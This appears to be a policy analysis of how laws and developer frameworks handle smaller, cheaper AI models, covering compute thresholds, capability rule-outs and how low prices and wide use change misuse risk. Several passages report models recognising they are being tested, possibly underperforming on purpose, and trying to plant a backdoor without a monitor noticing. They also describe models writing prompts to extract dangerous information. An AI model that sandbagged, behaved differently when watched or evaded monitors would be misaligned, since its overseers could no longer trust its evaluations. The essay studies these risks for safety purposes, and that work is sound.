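Under a separate exemption, signatories need not follow the Code's security rules against theft for a model that is less capable than at least one open-weight model (a model whose parameters anyone can download). This is presumably because a thief would gain little.

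### California's line at 10^26

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Unlike the EU's law, SB 53 provides no way to designate a model based on its abilities or number of users.

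This way of counting could put two small models with the same abilities on opposite sides of the threshold, depending on how the developer made them. If the developer removes parameters from a flagship that was over the threshold and retrains what remains, the result is arguably a modification of the flagship and keeps the flagship's total. If the developer trains a new small model on text the flagship generated, the count seems to restart from zero, because the law does not mention distillation or synthetic data.

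Most of the duties don't apply to a model below the threshold. The developer need not publish a transparency report when it releases the model, and it must have a safety framework only for its frontier models. The law encourages but does not require it to report critical safety incidents involving other models. The law can still apply when a small model is used with a large one, because it covers harm from a frontier model combined with other software if the frontier model materially contributed. If a frontier model directs several smaller models as agents, the developer could therefore still have duties over what they do together.

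California's legislators knew that they were leaving these models out. They wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but they acknowledged in their findings that models from those companies, or others behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in the future and require new legislation.

### When the flagships fall under the line too

The line also misses many models at the frontier. This became clear in December 2026, when Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published data on the company's model training in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set performance records, took less than 10^26 operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

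Whether this takes them outside SB 53 depends on what Anthropic counted. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, which the law also counts. If Anthropic had left it out, the legal totals could be much higher. Anthropic's figure could still differ from the legal total for a model that continues the training of an older one, because the law adds the older model's training.

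On that evidence, most of Anthropic's 2026 models are probably not frontier models under California law, though which ones are is guesswork. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov guessed that Mythos and Fable are above the law's threshold and that several Opus models are below it. If he is right about Opus, the Sonnet and Haiku models of the same generation are almost certainly below it too, unless Anthropic made them by cutting down a larger model.

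California's law covers Anthropic, because a company is a frontier developer if it has trained, or begun to train, even one model above the computing-power threshold. But its duties apply only to models above that threshold, so California probably requires no report on Haiku 5.5, even though the model meets Anthropic's CB-1 weapons threshold.

The problem is likely to get worse, because training methods keep improving. If they become three times as efficient each year, a model that needs 2 × 10^26 operations to train today will need about 7 × 10^25 next year. As small models approach the developers' danger thresholds, and the computing power needed to reach those thresholds falls, a fixed legal threshold becomes less likely to cover a dangerous small model. The EU's legal threshold has the same weakness, but it is ten times lower, and the Commission can change it without new legislation.

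California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, so that "frontier model" continues to mean a model at the frontier. A lower computing threshold could cover flagship models again while still excluding developers' smaller models, as the legislators intended. The department must also consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can check. A developer can estimate computing power before training, but nobody knows a model's abilities or number of users before it exists, which helps to explain why legislators like to use computing power.

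Other measures of training also have problems. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that labs pace themselves partly by pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan objects that this leaves out reinforcement learning. According to Radar Digital, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's combined capability index. Anthropic would rather combine tests of what finished models can do, how well they can evade monitoring and how much AI contributes to developing new AI. None of these measures includes the number of users, so a law based on them would cover more capable small models but not those that are merely popular.

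### New York and distilled models

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. It also covered any model distilled from one of these if the computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million.

The second part would cover models much smaller than a developer's largest. If a chip costs $2 an hour and sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, roughly a third of the EU's threshold. But a distilled model counts only if the model it learned from used more than 10^26 operations. If most Claude models are below that, the law would not cover a small model distilled from one of those, however capable it was.

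Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments to bring it closer to California's law. The developer of a small model needs to check whether the amended text keeps the distillation clause. The earlier bill was narrower than California's law in one respect, since harm had to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

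### Regulating the company instead

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that the law should apply to companies rather than individual models, for example to companies that spend more than a certain amount each year on AI research and development. Much of the danger, in their view, comes from what a company does as a whole, including how it uses models internally and protects them from theft. A company is also easier to identify than a model, which may have many versions and share its training with other models. If a company is covered, the law can also cover the models it trains with little computing power.

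SB 53 already limits its heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, to frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. But those duties cover only the companies' frontier models. A legislature could close much of this gap by requiring large developers to assess and report on every model they sell, as Anthropic already does voluntarily in its Risk Reports.

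The main objection to a company test is that a small company can build a dangerous model, and falling training costs make this more likely. At the chip price above, 10^25 operations cost about $14 million, before salaries and failed experiments. A company could afford that with revenue far below California's limit, or with no revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would cover a well-funded startup that earns nothing, but not a cheap project that copies a stronger model. A company test also covers harmless products, such as a large developer's translation model, and it doesn't determine how much protection each model needs.

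These objections are good reasons to keep a legal test that covers dangerous models from small companies. They are weaker reasons to exempt large companies' small models, since those companies already have the staff and evaluations to assess them. A test based on the company can determine who must produce evidence about a cheap model, but the choice of safeguards still depends on that evidence.

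## Testing whether a smaller model stays below a danger threshold

The developers' frameworks and the EU's Code of Practice allow lighter treatment for models that are not dangerous enough to need more, so the developer of a cheaper model has to show that the model qualifies. A finding that a model does not reach a capability threshold is called a rule-out. A developer can establish one by testing the model itself and comparing its scores with a score that represents the threshold. It can also infer one from a stronger model that did not reach the threshold.

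With both methods, passing a test shows that a model has the ability, but failing doesn't show that it lacks it, because the model may have had poor instructions, poor tools or too little time. OpenAI describes its results for the GPT-5.6 family as "a lower bound for potential capabilities", but showing that a model stays below a danger threshold requires an upper bound.

### Direct tests

The thresholds concern what people could do with a model. The most direct evidence comes from uplift trials, in which one group attempts a task with the model's help and another attempts it without. Developers also use red-teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help out of a model. Automated tests are faster and easier to repeat, but they measure what a model knows or can do alone, and a person using it might achieve more or less than that.

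OpenAI ran four automated tests on the GPT-5.6 models to judge whether they could help novices with known biological threats. It based the thresholds for these tests on the scores of human experts.

| What the test covers | Line | Best GPT-5.6 score |
|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments (350 questions) | 31% | 55.5% (Sol) |
| Fixing errors in published lab protocols (108 questions) | 54% | 43.5% (Sol) |
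| Fixing errors in unpublished lab protocols (156 questions) | 36.4% | 48.0% (Sol) |
| Tacit knowledge, which people usually pick up only by doing the work (60 questions) | 80% | 84.1% (Terra) |

The best score was above the threshold on three of the four tests. OpenAI suspected that two of those three tests had become too easy to distinguish between strong models, and it said that laboratory studies might still change its conclusion, but it treated all three models as High as a precaution.

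### Haiku 4.5 and its comparison with Sonnet 4

Anthropic had less evidence when it released Haiku 4.5 under ASL-2. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model, the company relied entirely on automated tests, with no uplift trials or expert red-teaming. Government testers had examined earlier models before release, but Anthropic did not arrange this here because it did not consider Haiku 4.5 a frontier model. Its published weapons results cover only biology, although the threshold also included chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

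Anthropic looked for the upper limit of the model's ability. It tested several snapshots of the model from different points in training, including "helpful-only" versions that lacked the usual training to refuse. It published the scores of the snapshot that did best on most tests, and found no significant difference between that snapshot and the one it released.

Its main comparison was with Sonnet 4, a larger model that it had released under ASL-2 in May 2025.

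| Test | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Lab protocols | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| DNA and protein sequences | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Cloning scenarios | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Reading scientific figures | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Virology questions | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Long-form virology, task 1 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Long-form virology, task 2 | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| Hard software tasks | 36.6% | 36.7% |
| Cyber challenges | 15 of 32 | 22 of 32 |

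The first four rows are parts of one test, LAB-Bench. In the long-form tasks, the model worked as an agent through the steps of acquiring a dangerous virus. A fifth biology test measured whether the model could design DNA that would get past the safety checks of companies that make DNA to order.

Anthropic used the software test as a proxy for the ability to do AI research independently and set the threshold at 50% of problems solved. Haiku 4.5 solved an average of 16.45 of 45 problems on a single try, about six short of the threshold. Anthropic's policy had no threshold for cybersecurity, so no cybersecurity score could have moved the model to ASL-3. Haiku 4.5 solved fewer cybersecurity challenges than Sonnet 4, even though Anthropic counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded once in 30 attempts.

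### Whether the mixed biology results were enough

Anthropic concluded that Haiku 4.5 was well below the ASL-3 thresholds in every field of concern. It reasoned that the model had scored "clearly below" Sonnet 4 on three of the five biology tests: LAB-Bench, the virology questions and the second long-form task.

Haiku 4.5 beat Sonnet 4 on the first long-form task mainly because it scored higher for designing genetic sequences, 0.87 against 0.70. But on the second task it scored only 0.19 for sequence design, against 0.69 for Sonnet 4, so Anthropic judged that it was not reliably good at this. On the DNA-screening test, both models had already mastered most of the criteria. On the one that remained difficult, Haiku 4.5 scored 0.5, ahead of even Sonnet 4.5 at 0.42, but still did not pass consistently. Anthropic also ran its tests for the next level up, ASL-4, and Haiku 4.5 scored clearly below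 Sonnet 4 on all of them.

The argument about sequence design is reasonable. The overall score on each long-form task is almost exactly the product of the sequence design and protocol design scores (0.19 × 0.87 gives 0.17), so a low score on either lowers the total. This suits a threat in which a person needs every step to succeed. But Haiku 4.5 scored slightly higher than Sonnet 4 on protocol design in both tasks, and in the first it also scored higher than Opus 4.1, which had ASL-3 protections (0.88 to 0.85). The low total on the second task is therefore reassuring only if the user cannot get a working sequence design elsewhere.

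"Clearly below" is too strong for the virology questions. If Anthropic's test had 350 questions, like OpenAI's version, and each model answered each question once, two equally good models would differ by four points or more about a quarter of the time.

The claim that the model was "well below" the threshold is also doubtful. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 treats a score above 0.80 on the long-form tasks as notable, and Haiku 4.5 had reached 0.76 on one of them. On the virology questions, Haiku 4.5 scored 0.32, compared with an expert average of 0.221 given in the same document. That score would also have passed OpenAI's 31% line, assuming that the two companies score the test in the same way.

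The results do support the conclusion that Haiku 4.5 was about as dangerous as Sonnet 4. The rule-out therefore depended on Anthropic's earlier decision about Sonnet 4, for which it had better evidence. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for the Claude 4 models describes weapons tests that included uplift trials and expert red-teaming. Even so, Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4, the larger of the two models it released in May 2025, had reached the ASL-3 threshold.

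Releasing Haiku 4.5 under ASL-2 was defensible, because nothing in the results suggests that it was more dangerous overall than a model already on sale under the same protections. A full uplift trial might not have been worth the cost for a small model. But Anthropic could have asked a few virologists to review Haiku 4.5's answers on the first long-form task, which would have cost much less and addressed the result that least fitted its conclusion.

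### Inferring a rule-out from a stronger model

OpenAI openly relied on a test of GPT-5.6 Sol to conclude that the smaller Terra and Luna were also below its Critical threshold in cybersecurity. It had Sol look for flaws in widely used, well-defended software, including browsers, over several days and with a great deal of computing power. Sol found credible flaws and partly exploited some of them, but it never produced a complete working attack. OpenAI did not repeat the test with Terra and Luna, noting that they were smaller and had scored lower on simpler tests.

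One of the simpler tests was a set of 63 hacking puzzles. Sol scored 96.7%, followed by Terra, which beat the previous flagship, GPT-5.5. Luna scored between GPT-5.5 and the older GPT-5.4. Sol, Terra and Luna all passed OpenAI's threshold for High. OpenAI called this the first family in which smaller and faster models had received that rating, although its *GPT‑5.5 Instant System Card* had already treated a model built for quick answers as High in both cybersecurity and biology.

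Anthropic reasoned similarly about Sonnet 5, released in June 2026. Because the model did not advance the company's frontier, Anthropic again used only automated tests and did no dedicated red-teaming for chemical weapons. It found Sonnet 5 comparable to Opus 4.8 in biology and concluded, as it had for Opus 4.8, that the model gave limited help with new weapons to people who could not otherwise develop them. On AI research, it relied on its finding that the stronger Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold.

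Anthropic compared Haiku 5.5's ability to help develop new biological weapons with that of three stronger models: Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1. None of those three met CB-2, the threshold for new weapons, and Haiku 5.5 was well below all of them, so Anthropic concluded that it did not meet CB-2 either.

If Sol cannot do something, Luna probably can't either, but Sol's High rating does not mean that Luna should be rated High too. To decide whether the small model meets the lower threshold, a developer has to test it directly or assume that it does. Anthropic treated both Sonnet 5 and Haiku 5.5 as meeting CB-1, the threshold for known weapons, while acknowledging that it is hard to be confident whether Sonnet 5 does. But a developer that has already put the stricter safeguards in place has much less need to know whether the model meets the threshold.

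The inference at the higher threshold has three premises: that dangerous skills increase with general capability, that the tests drew out everything the models could do, and that the developer judged the stronger model correctly.

### Dangerous skills and general capability

The GPT-5.6 results mostly support the first premise. Sol scored highest, Terra second and Luna third on both the hacking puzzles and ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks.

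Terra's lead over Sol on tacit knowledge is weak evidence against it. The test has only 60 questions, so each is worth 1.7 points. The 84.1% score also counts every refusal as correct, to avoid underestimating models that hold back. A model that refuses more often can therefore score higher without knowing more.

The results in biology are harder to dismiss. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model receives RNA sequences with measurements of how well each performs an undisclosed function. The model has to predict the measurements for other sequences, then design new ones that score as high as possible. Haiku 5.5 predicted better than Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, although it is much weaker overall. But it struggled to turn its predictions into designs and did poorly on longer, open-ended research. Since CB-2 concerns replacing a leading specialist through a whole project, Anthropic could reasonably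 conclude that one strong skill was not enough to meet that threshold.

Sonnet 5 produced a similar exception. In a test of predicting which altered virus shells would assemble correctly, it outperformed both Opus models in the comparison and, using only its own knowledge, a specialized protein model. Its performance dropped sharply when Anthropic gave it potentially misleading data to learn from, which the company took as a sign of poor scientific judgment. Sonnet 5 also beat Opus 4.7 on one AI research task, writing a compiler, by 76.1% to 70.4%, but Mythos 5 scored 85.3% and the threshold was 90%. A developer could say that Sonnet 5 was weaker at everything that mattered if it used Mythos 5 as its reference, but not if it used only Opus 4.7.

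General capability can also make a small model look more dangerous than it is. On GDPval-AA, a test of office work, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026) gives Haiku 5.5 a score of 1620, against 735 for Haiku 4.5 and 1840 for Sonnet 5.5. Haiku 5.5 had closed about four-fifths of the gap between Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5.5. It was much further behind Sonnet 5.5 in hacking. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Haiku 5.5 completed 3.3% of a set of multi-stage cyber challenges, while Sonnet 5.5 completed 46.1% and Opus 5.5 completed 67.6%. In another test, Haiku 5.5 used known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine to run its own code in only four of 410 attempts. Anthropic had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for these tests.

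Training choices can also separate dangerous skills from general ability. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Opus 5* that Opus 5 matches or beats Fable 5 on many practical tasks but is weaker at cyberattacks and dangerous biology, partly because Anthropic avoided training it in those areas. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all of its cyber tests.

This makes a model like Opus 5 a risky reference. If a developer deliberately kept a flagship weak in biology but did not take the same care with a small model, the small model could be worse overall and still know more about pathogens, so the developer has to compare the two models in the dangerous field itself. Anthropic and OpenAI both did this, but with simpler tests than the ones that had determined whether the stronger model crossed the threshold. Sol failed to reach Critical mainly because it was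 poor at deciding which flaws to pursue, and short hacking puzzles do not measure that judgment well. Still, Luna does worse on the puzzles and is unlikely to have better judgment over several days of work.

The premise applies only to what a model is able to do. Anthropic notes that a less capable model can still act in ways its developer did not intend, so the company assesses that risk separately for Haiku 5.5.

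### Getting a model to do its best

A comparison can mislead if the testers drew out more of one model's ability than the other's. The scoring method can also change the result. On the tacit-knowledge test, GPT-5.4 scored 65% with refusals marked wrong and 83.8% with refusals marked right, so the same answers could fall above or below the 80% line.

Technical problems have smaller effects, but they can still matter when a score is close to a threshold. During Sonnet 5's first long-form virology task, outside databases limited how often the model could send requests, which made three subtasks impossible. Anthropic estimated that this affected 3.33% of trials. The model scored 0.79, against a mark of 0.80. Anthropic treated Sonnet 5 as meeting CB-1 regardless of this result, but a margin of 0.01 would not have been credible grounds for ruling that out.

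Ruling out a dangerous ability is more reliable when the developer uses the highest score from any snapshot of the model on each test, because this is less likely to miss an ability. Anthropic did this for Sonnet 5. For Haiku 4.5, it reported only the snapshot that did best on most tests, which may not have been the best on all of them.

Models may also hold back on purpose, or behave differently because they recognize a test. Anthropic declined to report full results from one set of tests of harmful behavior because Haiku 4.5 often remarked that it was being tested, according to a passage from the model's system card quoted by Willison (2025). Sonnet 5 made such remarks significantly more than earlier models, and its internal activity seemed largely to distinguish tests from real use, although Anthropic saw only modest effects on its behavior. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists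 as a limitation of its analysis that this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

Those concerns arose mostly in tests of behavior, but they also matter for capability tests, because a model that recognizes a weapons test could deliberately do badly. Using a helpful-only version reduces ordinary refusals but does not rule out deliberate underperformance.

Another result for Haiku 5.5 shows how hard it can be to tell unwillingness from inability. Anthropic gave the model an ordinary job and tested whether it could also do something harmful, such as installing a backdoor, before an automated monitor noticed. When the monitor could not read the model's reasoning, Haiku 5.5 succeeded 6% of the time on one test, compared with 49% for Opus 5.5. Haiku 5.5's rate was low partly because it often declined to try. That is a good sign about its behavior, but it means the 6% is not an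 upper limit on its ability.

### Mistakes about the stronger model

If the developer was wrong about the stronger model, the argument for the weaker one fails too. SecureBio, the security company Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute tested only GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI. This was a sensible use of their time if Sol's capabilities are the upper limit for the whole family, but it means most of the outside evidence about Terra and Luna is indirect.

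Sol's results leave some doubt about OpenAI's judgment that it is below Critical. Irregular found that Sol could discover serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used systems, though it solved only 19 of 197 challenges of this kind. In the UK institute's test, Sol completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in seven of ten attempts, compared with two for GPT-5.5. Both organizations also found important limits, either in the model or in how realistic the tests were. If Sol could in fact reach Critical with better tools, Terra and Luna might still be below it, but OpenAI could no longer infer that from Sol's results and would have to test them directly.

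Anthropic's three reference models for Haiku 5.5 provide less independent support than they appear to. Anthropic ruled out CB-2 for Sonnet 5.5 because Opus 5.5 had not reached it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 argues that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. A mistake about Mythos 5.1 could therefore affect all three.

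MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, notes that Anthropic used several human-run evaluations as well as automated ones before releasing the model. It adds that the newest automated test for CB-2, the RNA task, dates from May 2026. Haiku 5.5 has already beaten Mythos 5.1 on part of that task, so the task may no longer rank models reliably.

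When a conclusion about a reference model is applied to a weaker model, any uncertainty about the reference model applies to the weaker model too. Anthropic was unsure how much Opus 4.8 might speed up weapons work by people who already had the expertise, and it repeated that reservation for Sonnet 5.

### The dispute over GPT-5.4 Pro

Developers sometimes make the opposite inference, from a weaker version to a stronger one. On March 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and the more expensive GPT-5.4 Pro, but the system card covered only Thinking. Parv Mahajan and a co-author (2026) objected in *the current sota model was released without safety evals* that Pro was probably the best model in the world at many tasks relevant to catastrophic risk, including biological research, and that they could find no public safety tests of it. They had noticed the gap after accidentally spending $6,000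 on biology tests of the earlier GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking. GPT-5.2 Pro did much better than they expected.

They soon corrected part of the accusation, after readers pointed out that Pro was probably the same model as Thinking, with extra computing power to work on several answers at once and choose the best. If so, the tests of Thinking had already covered the underlying model. OpenAI had made this argument about GPT-5 in 2025, calling the ordinary version's results "strong proxies" for Pro. But because GPT-5 was close to the High threshold in biology, OpenAI also ran its biology tests on Pro.

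Mahajan and the co-author kept their recommendation for independent tests, since outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had done the same for GPT-5.4 Pro. Their post also quotes objections to the earlier release of o3-pro. The policy researcher Miles Brundage argued that *system* cards exist because more than the model matters, and that OpenAI should say so if it had skipped a full assessment. Mowshowitz wanted to see o3-pro's own scores, which were presumably different.

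The critics were right that having the same parameters is not enough. A system's capability also depends on how much computing power it uses when it runs, so a finding about the ordinary setting sets no upper limit on a stronger one. Still, they thought it highly unlikely that GPT-5.4 Pro posed a catastrophic risk, largely because OpenAI's filters protected it too.

OpenAI's later position answers much of the objection. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* generally treats results for GPT-5.5 as strong proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro, but the company tested Pro separately where it judged that Pro's extra computing could materially change the risk or the safeguards needed.

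The same problem can arise with cheap models. Haiku 5.5 has an adjustable effort setting, and it is cheap enough that customers can run it many times and have another model pick the best answer. A test showing that Haiku stays below the danger threshold at one effort setting and on one attempt would not cover that use.

### What a sound rule-out must show

A developer should first list the steps a person would need to cause the harm, then show which of them the model cannot supply. Anthropic relied on three out of five tests for Haiku 4.5, but counting tests this way gives a quiz on laboratory methods the same weight as an attempt at the whole task. A step the model cannot supply should also count for little if the person could easily get it elsewhere.

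The gap between a model's score and the danger threshold has to be larger than the likely error. When the handling of refusals can change a score by 19 points, a four-point gap is not enough. The inference that a weaker model is below the threshold is therefore stronger when that model is far behind, as Haiku 5.5 is in cyberattacks. It is weaker for a model such as Sonnet 5.5, which almost equals Opus 5.5 overall and scored close to it on the tests for known weapons.

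The smaller model and the model it is compared with need an equal chance to do well, so the developer should test versions that do not refuse, with the same tools and at the highest effort setting that customers can buy. If a model is cheap, the tests should also allow as many attempts as an attacker could afford. The developer has to measure the dangerous skill itself, because a model with a lower general score can still be strong in one field.

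The developer should have tested the stronger model directly, under the current definition of the threshold, and with human participants if the threshold concerns how much a model helps people. Anthropic changed its definitions for new weapons and automated research between its previous Risk Report and the August 2026 report, so an older finding may need rechecking before it is used to assess a new model.

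If the weaker model outscores the stronger one on a relevant test, the developer has to explain why that does not matter or test further. Anthropic had good reason to discount Haiku 5.5's success with RNA, because the model could not turn its predictions into designs. OpenAI's separate biology tests of GPT-5 Pro are a good example of further testing, which the company chose because the model was close to the threshold. If the developer can do neither, it should treat the model as having reached the threshold.

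## Estimating how wide use and low price change the risk

A sound rule-out shows that a model is very unlikely to give decisive help with one kind of catastrophe, but not how much other harm the model will do once millions of people can use it cheaply. That other harm is the main reason to set safeguards by exposure.

Phishing emails, which trick people into opening a malicious link or attachment, are a good example. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) point out in *AI safety is not a model property* that a phishing email is just an ordinary email, which might remind someone of a deadline and ask them to click a link. The harmful part is the page behind the link, which the model has no access to, so the only way for a model to reliably refuse to write phishing emails is to refuse to write any emails. Writing them doesn't require a flagship model either. The models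 that Narayanan and Kapoor tried could already write persuasive phishing emails tailored to one person, and today's small models are much better.

For a crime like this, the model's low scores in virology are irrelevant and its refusals offer little protection.

Exposure also matters for accidental harm. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 100,000 conversations, a million conversations a day produce ten such answers, and a hundred million produce a thousand. If a developer's cheaper model has the same failure rate as its flagship but ten times the traffic, halving the cheaper model's failure rate prevents ten times as many harmful answers as halving the flagship's.

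### Harms that grow with volume and harms that do not

Ten times as many users may not increase the risk of the gravest harms. According to WDBO, a Florida radio station, Anthropic said that its 2025 models, such as Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, were well below the point where they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology. If that is right, a thousand experts using them would have got no further than one. The number of people who try affects the risk once a model can supply the step they lack.

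Some cyberattacks require advanced skills or large resources, while others rely on trying simple methods against many targets. In its threat model for GPT-5.6, OpenAI lists three catastrophic scenarios: an intrusion into industrial control systems, a flaw in widely used software that lets an attack spread by itself, and a multi-billion-dollar theft from international banks. It judges that attackers still lack the skills, money or equipment for these. But it also designs its safeguards against small groups with moderate skills and few resources that carry out "spray and pray" operations, trying the same methods on many poorly defended systems and taking whatever they can get. OpenAI describes its models' recent gains in hacking as "broad but shallow", which suits this kind of attack well.

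The harm from fraud also grows with volume. In August 2025 Anthropic described criminals using AI to run a romance scam bot, a store for stolen payment cards and a service selling false identities. Each new victim adds to the losses, so a cheap model that can hold ten times as many conversations could do nearly ten times the damage. The damage grows more slowly once the criminals run out of people to contact or bank accounts to move the money through.

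Influence campaigns probably grow more slowly, because producing more articles is far easier than finding more readers. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) reported that people in Russia, Iran, China and Saudi Arabia were using AI to produce political satire and other propaganda. Google had also seen attempts to use its Gemini models to produce articles and other material for such campaigns, but it had not found that material in circulation and saw no breakthrough from these attempts. If these campaigns are limited by readers' attention, a cheaper model will not help them much.

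### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

A low price lets an attacker make up for a model's weakness by trying again. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, whatever happened in the others. The chance that one attempt fails is 1 − p, and the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

In an invented example, an attempt with a flagship costs $20 and succeeds 20% of the time. An attempt with a small model costs $1 and succeeds 1% of the time.

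| Budget | Flagship | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | No attempts | 10 attempts, 10% chance of success |
| $20 | 1 attempt, 20% | 20 attempts, 18% |
| $100 | 5 attempts, 67% | 100 attempts, 63% |
| $400 | 20 attempts, 99% | 400 attempts, 98% |

The flagship is twenty times as likely as the small model to succeed on each attempt, but the attacker does almost equally well with either because the average cost of a success is $100 with both. That cost is the price of an attempt divided by its chance of success. The small model also allows attempts by people who could not afford even one with the flagship.

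Real price gaps can be wider than this. Haiku 5.5 costs one-eightieth as much per token as Fable 5.2, so a $20 attempt would cost 25 cents if both models used the same number of tokens. At that price, Haiku would need a success rate of 0.25% to match the successes per dollar of a flagship that succeeds 20% of the time. With prompts long enough to incur Haiku's higher rate, it would need a success rate of 1.25%.

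Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, made a similar comparison with real models. They had Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write prompts intended to extract dangerous information from another model, and looked for the most effective prompt. Both models had the same budget, and a prompt from Sonnet was assumed to cost 10 to 100 times as much as one from Haiku. Across 223 combinations of budget, price and other settings, neither model produced the most effective prompt more than 54% of the time. In one case Sonnet's prompts were better and improved faster as it wrote more of them, but Haiku still produced the most effective prompt because it could write ten times as many.

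### Where cheap attempts stop helping

The calculation assumes that an attacker can recognize a success at no cost. A hacker knows immediately when a stolen password works, but someone with 100 sets of instructions for making a toxin, one of them correct, has to test them in a laboratory. If each test in the example above cost $50, a success would cost $350 on average with the flagship and $5,100 with the small model. Real laboratory work costs far more than $50 and can injure the person doing it. The expense and danger of testing are a strong reason to think cheap tokens matter little for biological weapons.

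The attempts may also fail for the same reason. A 1% success rate could mean that the model has a 1% chance against any target, or that it always succeeds against one target in a hundred and never against the rest. In the second case, 100 attempts against one bank have a 1% chance of success, not the 63% they would have if the attempts were independent. Haiku 5.5 succeeded in four of 410 attempts to exploit Chrome's JavaScript engine, a rate of about 1%, but if all four involved the same flaw, more attempts at the other flaws might achieve nothing. The difference doesn't matter to an attacker who doesn't care which target they breach. One attempt against each of 100 targets produces one success on average in either case, so a weak model is suited to attacking many targets indiscriminately ("spray and pray").

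If p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, is zero, more attempts will not help. Long tasks push p toward zero because a mistake at any step can ruin the whole attempt. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step attack 37% of the time if it cannot recover from mistakes. At 95% per step, it succeeds only 0.6% of the time, about sixty times less often. A much cheaper model can therefore still produce fewer successful attacks for the same money if it is somewhat less reliable at each step.

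It is hard to show that the success rate p is zero, though. If p is 1%, a test with 100 attempts has a 37% chance of finding no successes. A developer needs about 300 failures in a row to be 95% confident that p is below 1%. If the model is cheap, the developer can easily afford the extra attempts.

Repeated attempts also make an attacker easier to catch. OpenAI tests how consistently its models can exploit flaws in web applications, partly because a consistent model might evade systems that look for large numbers of attempts. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of getting the attacker's account closed. With a 1% chance of success per attempt, the attacker loses the account before succeeding about two times in three. With a 20% chance, the attacker succeeds first ten times in eleven. Closing accounts is a weak protection if the attacker can easily open another.

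### Forecasting rare behavior from small samples

If a developer knew how often each of its models failed, it could multiply each failure rate by that model's traffic and compare the results. But a typical test has hundreds or thousands of prompts, while the models in use answer billions a day, so a failure too rare to appear in the test may still happen regularly after release.

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, developed a way to estimate such failures. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so even a prompt that it nearly always refuses has some small chance of producing a harmful answer. If n prompts have chances p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, the chance of at least one harmful answer is:

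1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

This is the formula for repeated attempts, with a different p for each prompt. A few prompts with unusually high chances often account for much of the total, and a small sample will probably miss them. The researchers therefore forecast the highest chance in a larger sample.

They found that when the highest chance is written as a power of ten, its exponent shrinks by roughly the same factor each time the number of prompts rises tenfold. Say the worst of 100 prompts has a chance of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has a chance of 10⁻⁴, so the exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold rise, the worst of 10,000 prompts will have a chance of about 1 in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 60. No prompt in the original test came close to working, but the forecast shows that some prompt probably will. In practice, the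 researchers fit the trend to the ten highest chances in their sample.

They tested the method with prompts asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the risk from the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts, and were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. They also forecast the chance that at least one of up to 500,000 prompts would produce a particular harmful answer. Those forecasts, made from 1,000 prompts, were typically off by a factor of about 20. Forecasts with errors that large could easily miss a tenfold difference between two models, but would still distinguish a failure expected once a decade from one expected every day.

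The method works on small models as well as large ones, since the tests included versions of Haiku. Its main weakness is that it assumes prompts after release will resemble those in the test. Attackers change their prompts when the old ones fail, and a price cut can bring in customers with different requests. The researchers also extrapolated no more than about a thousandfold, not nearly enough to reach the billions of prompts a popular model receives.

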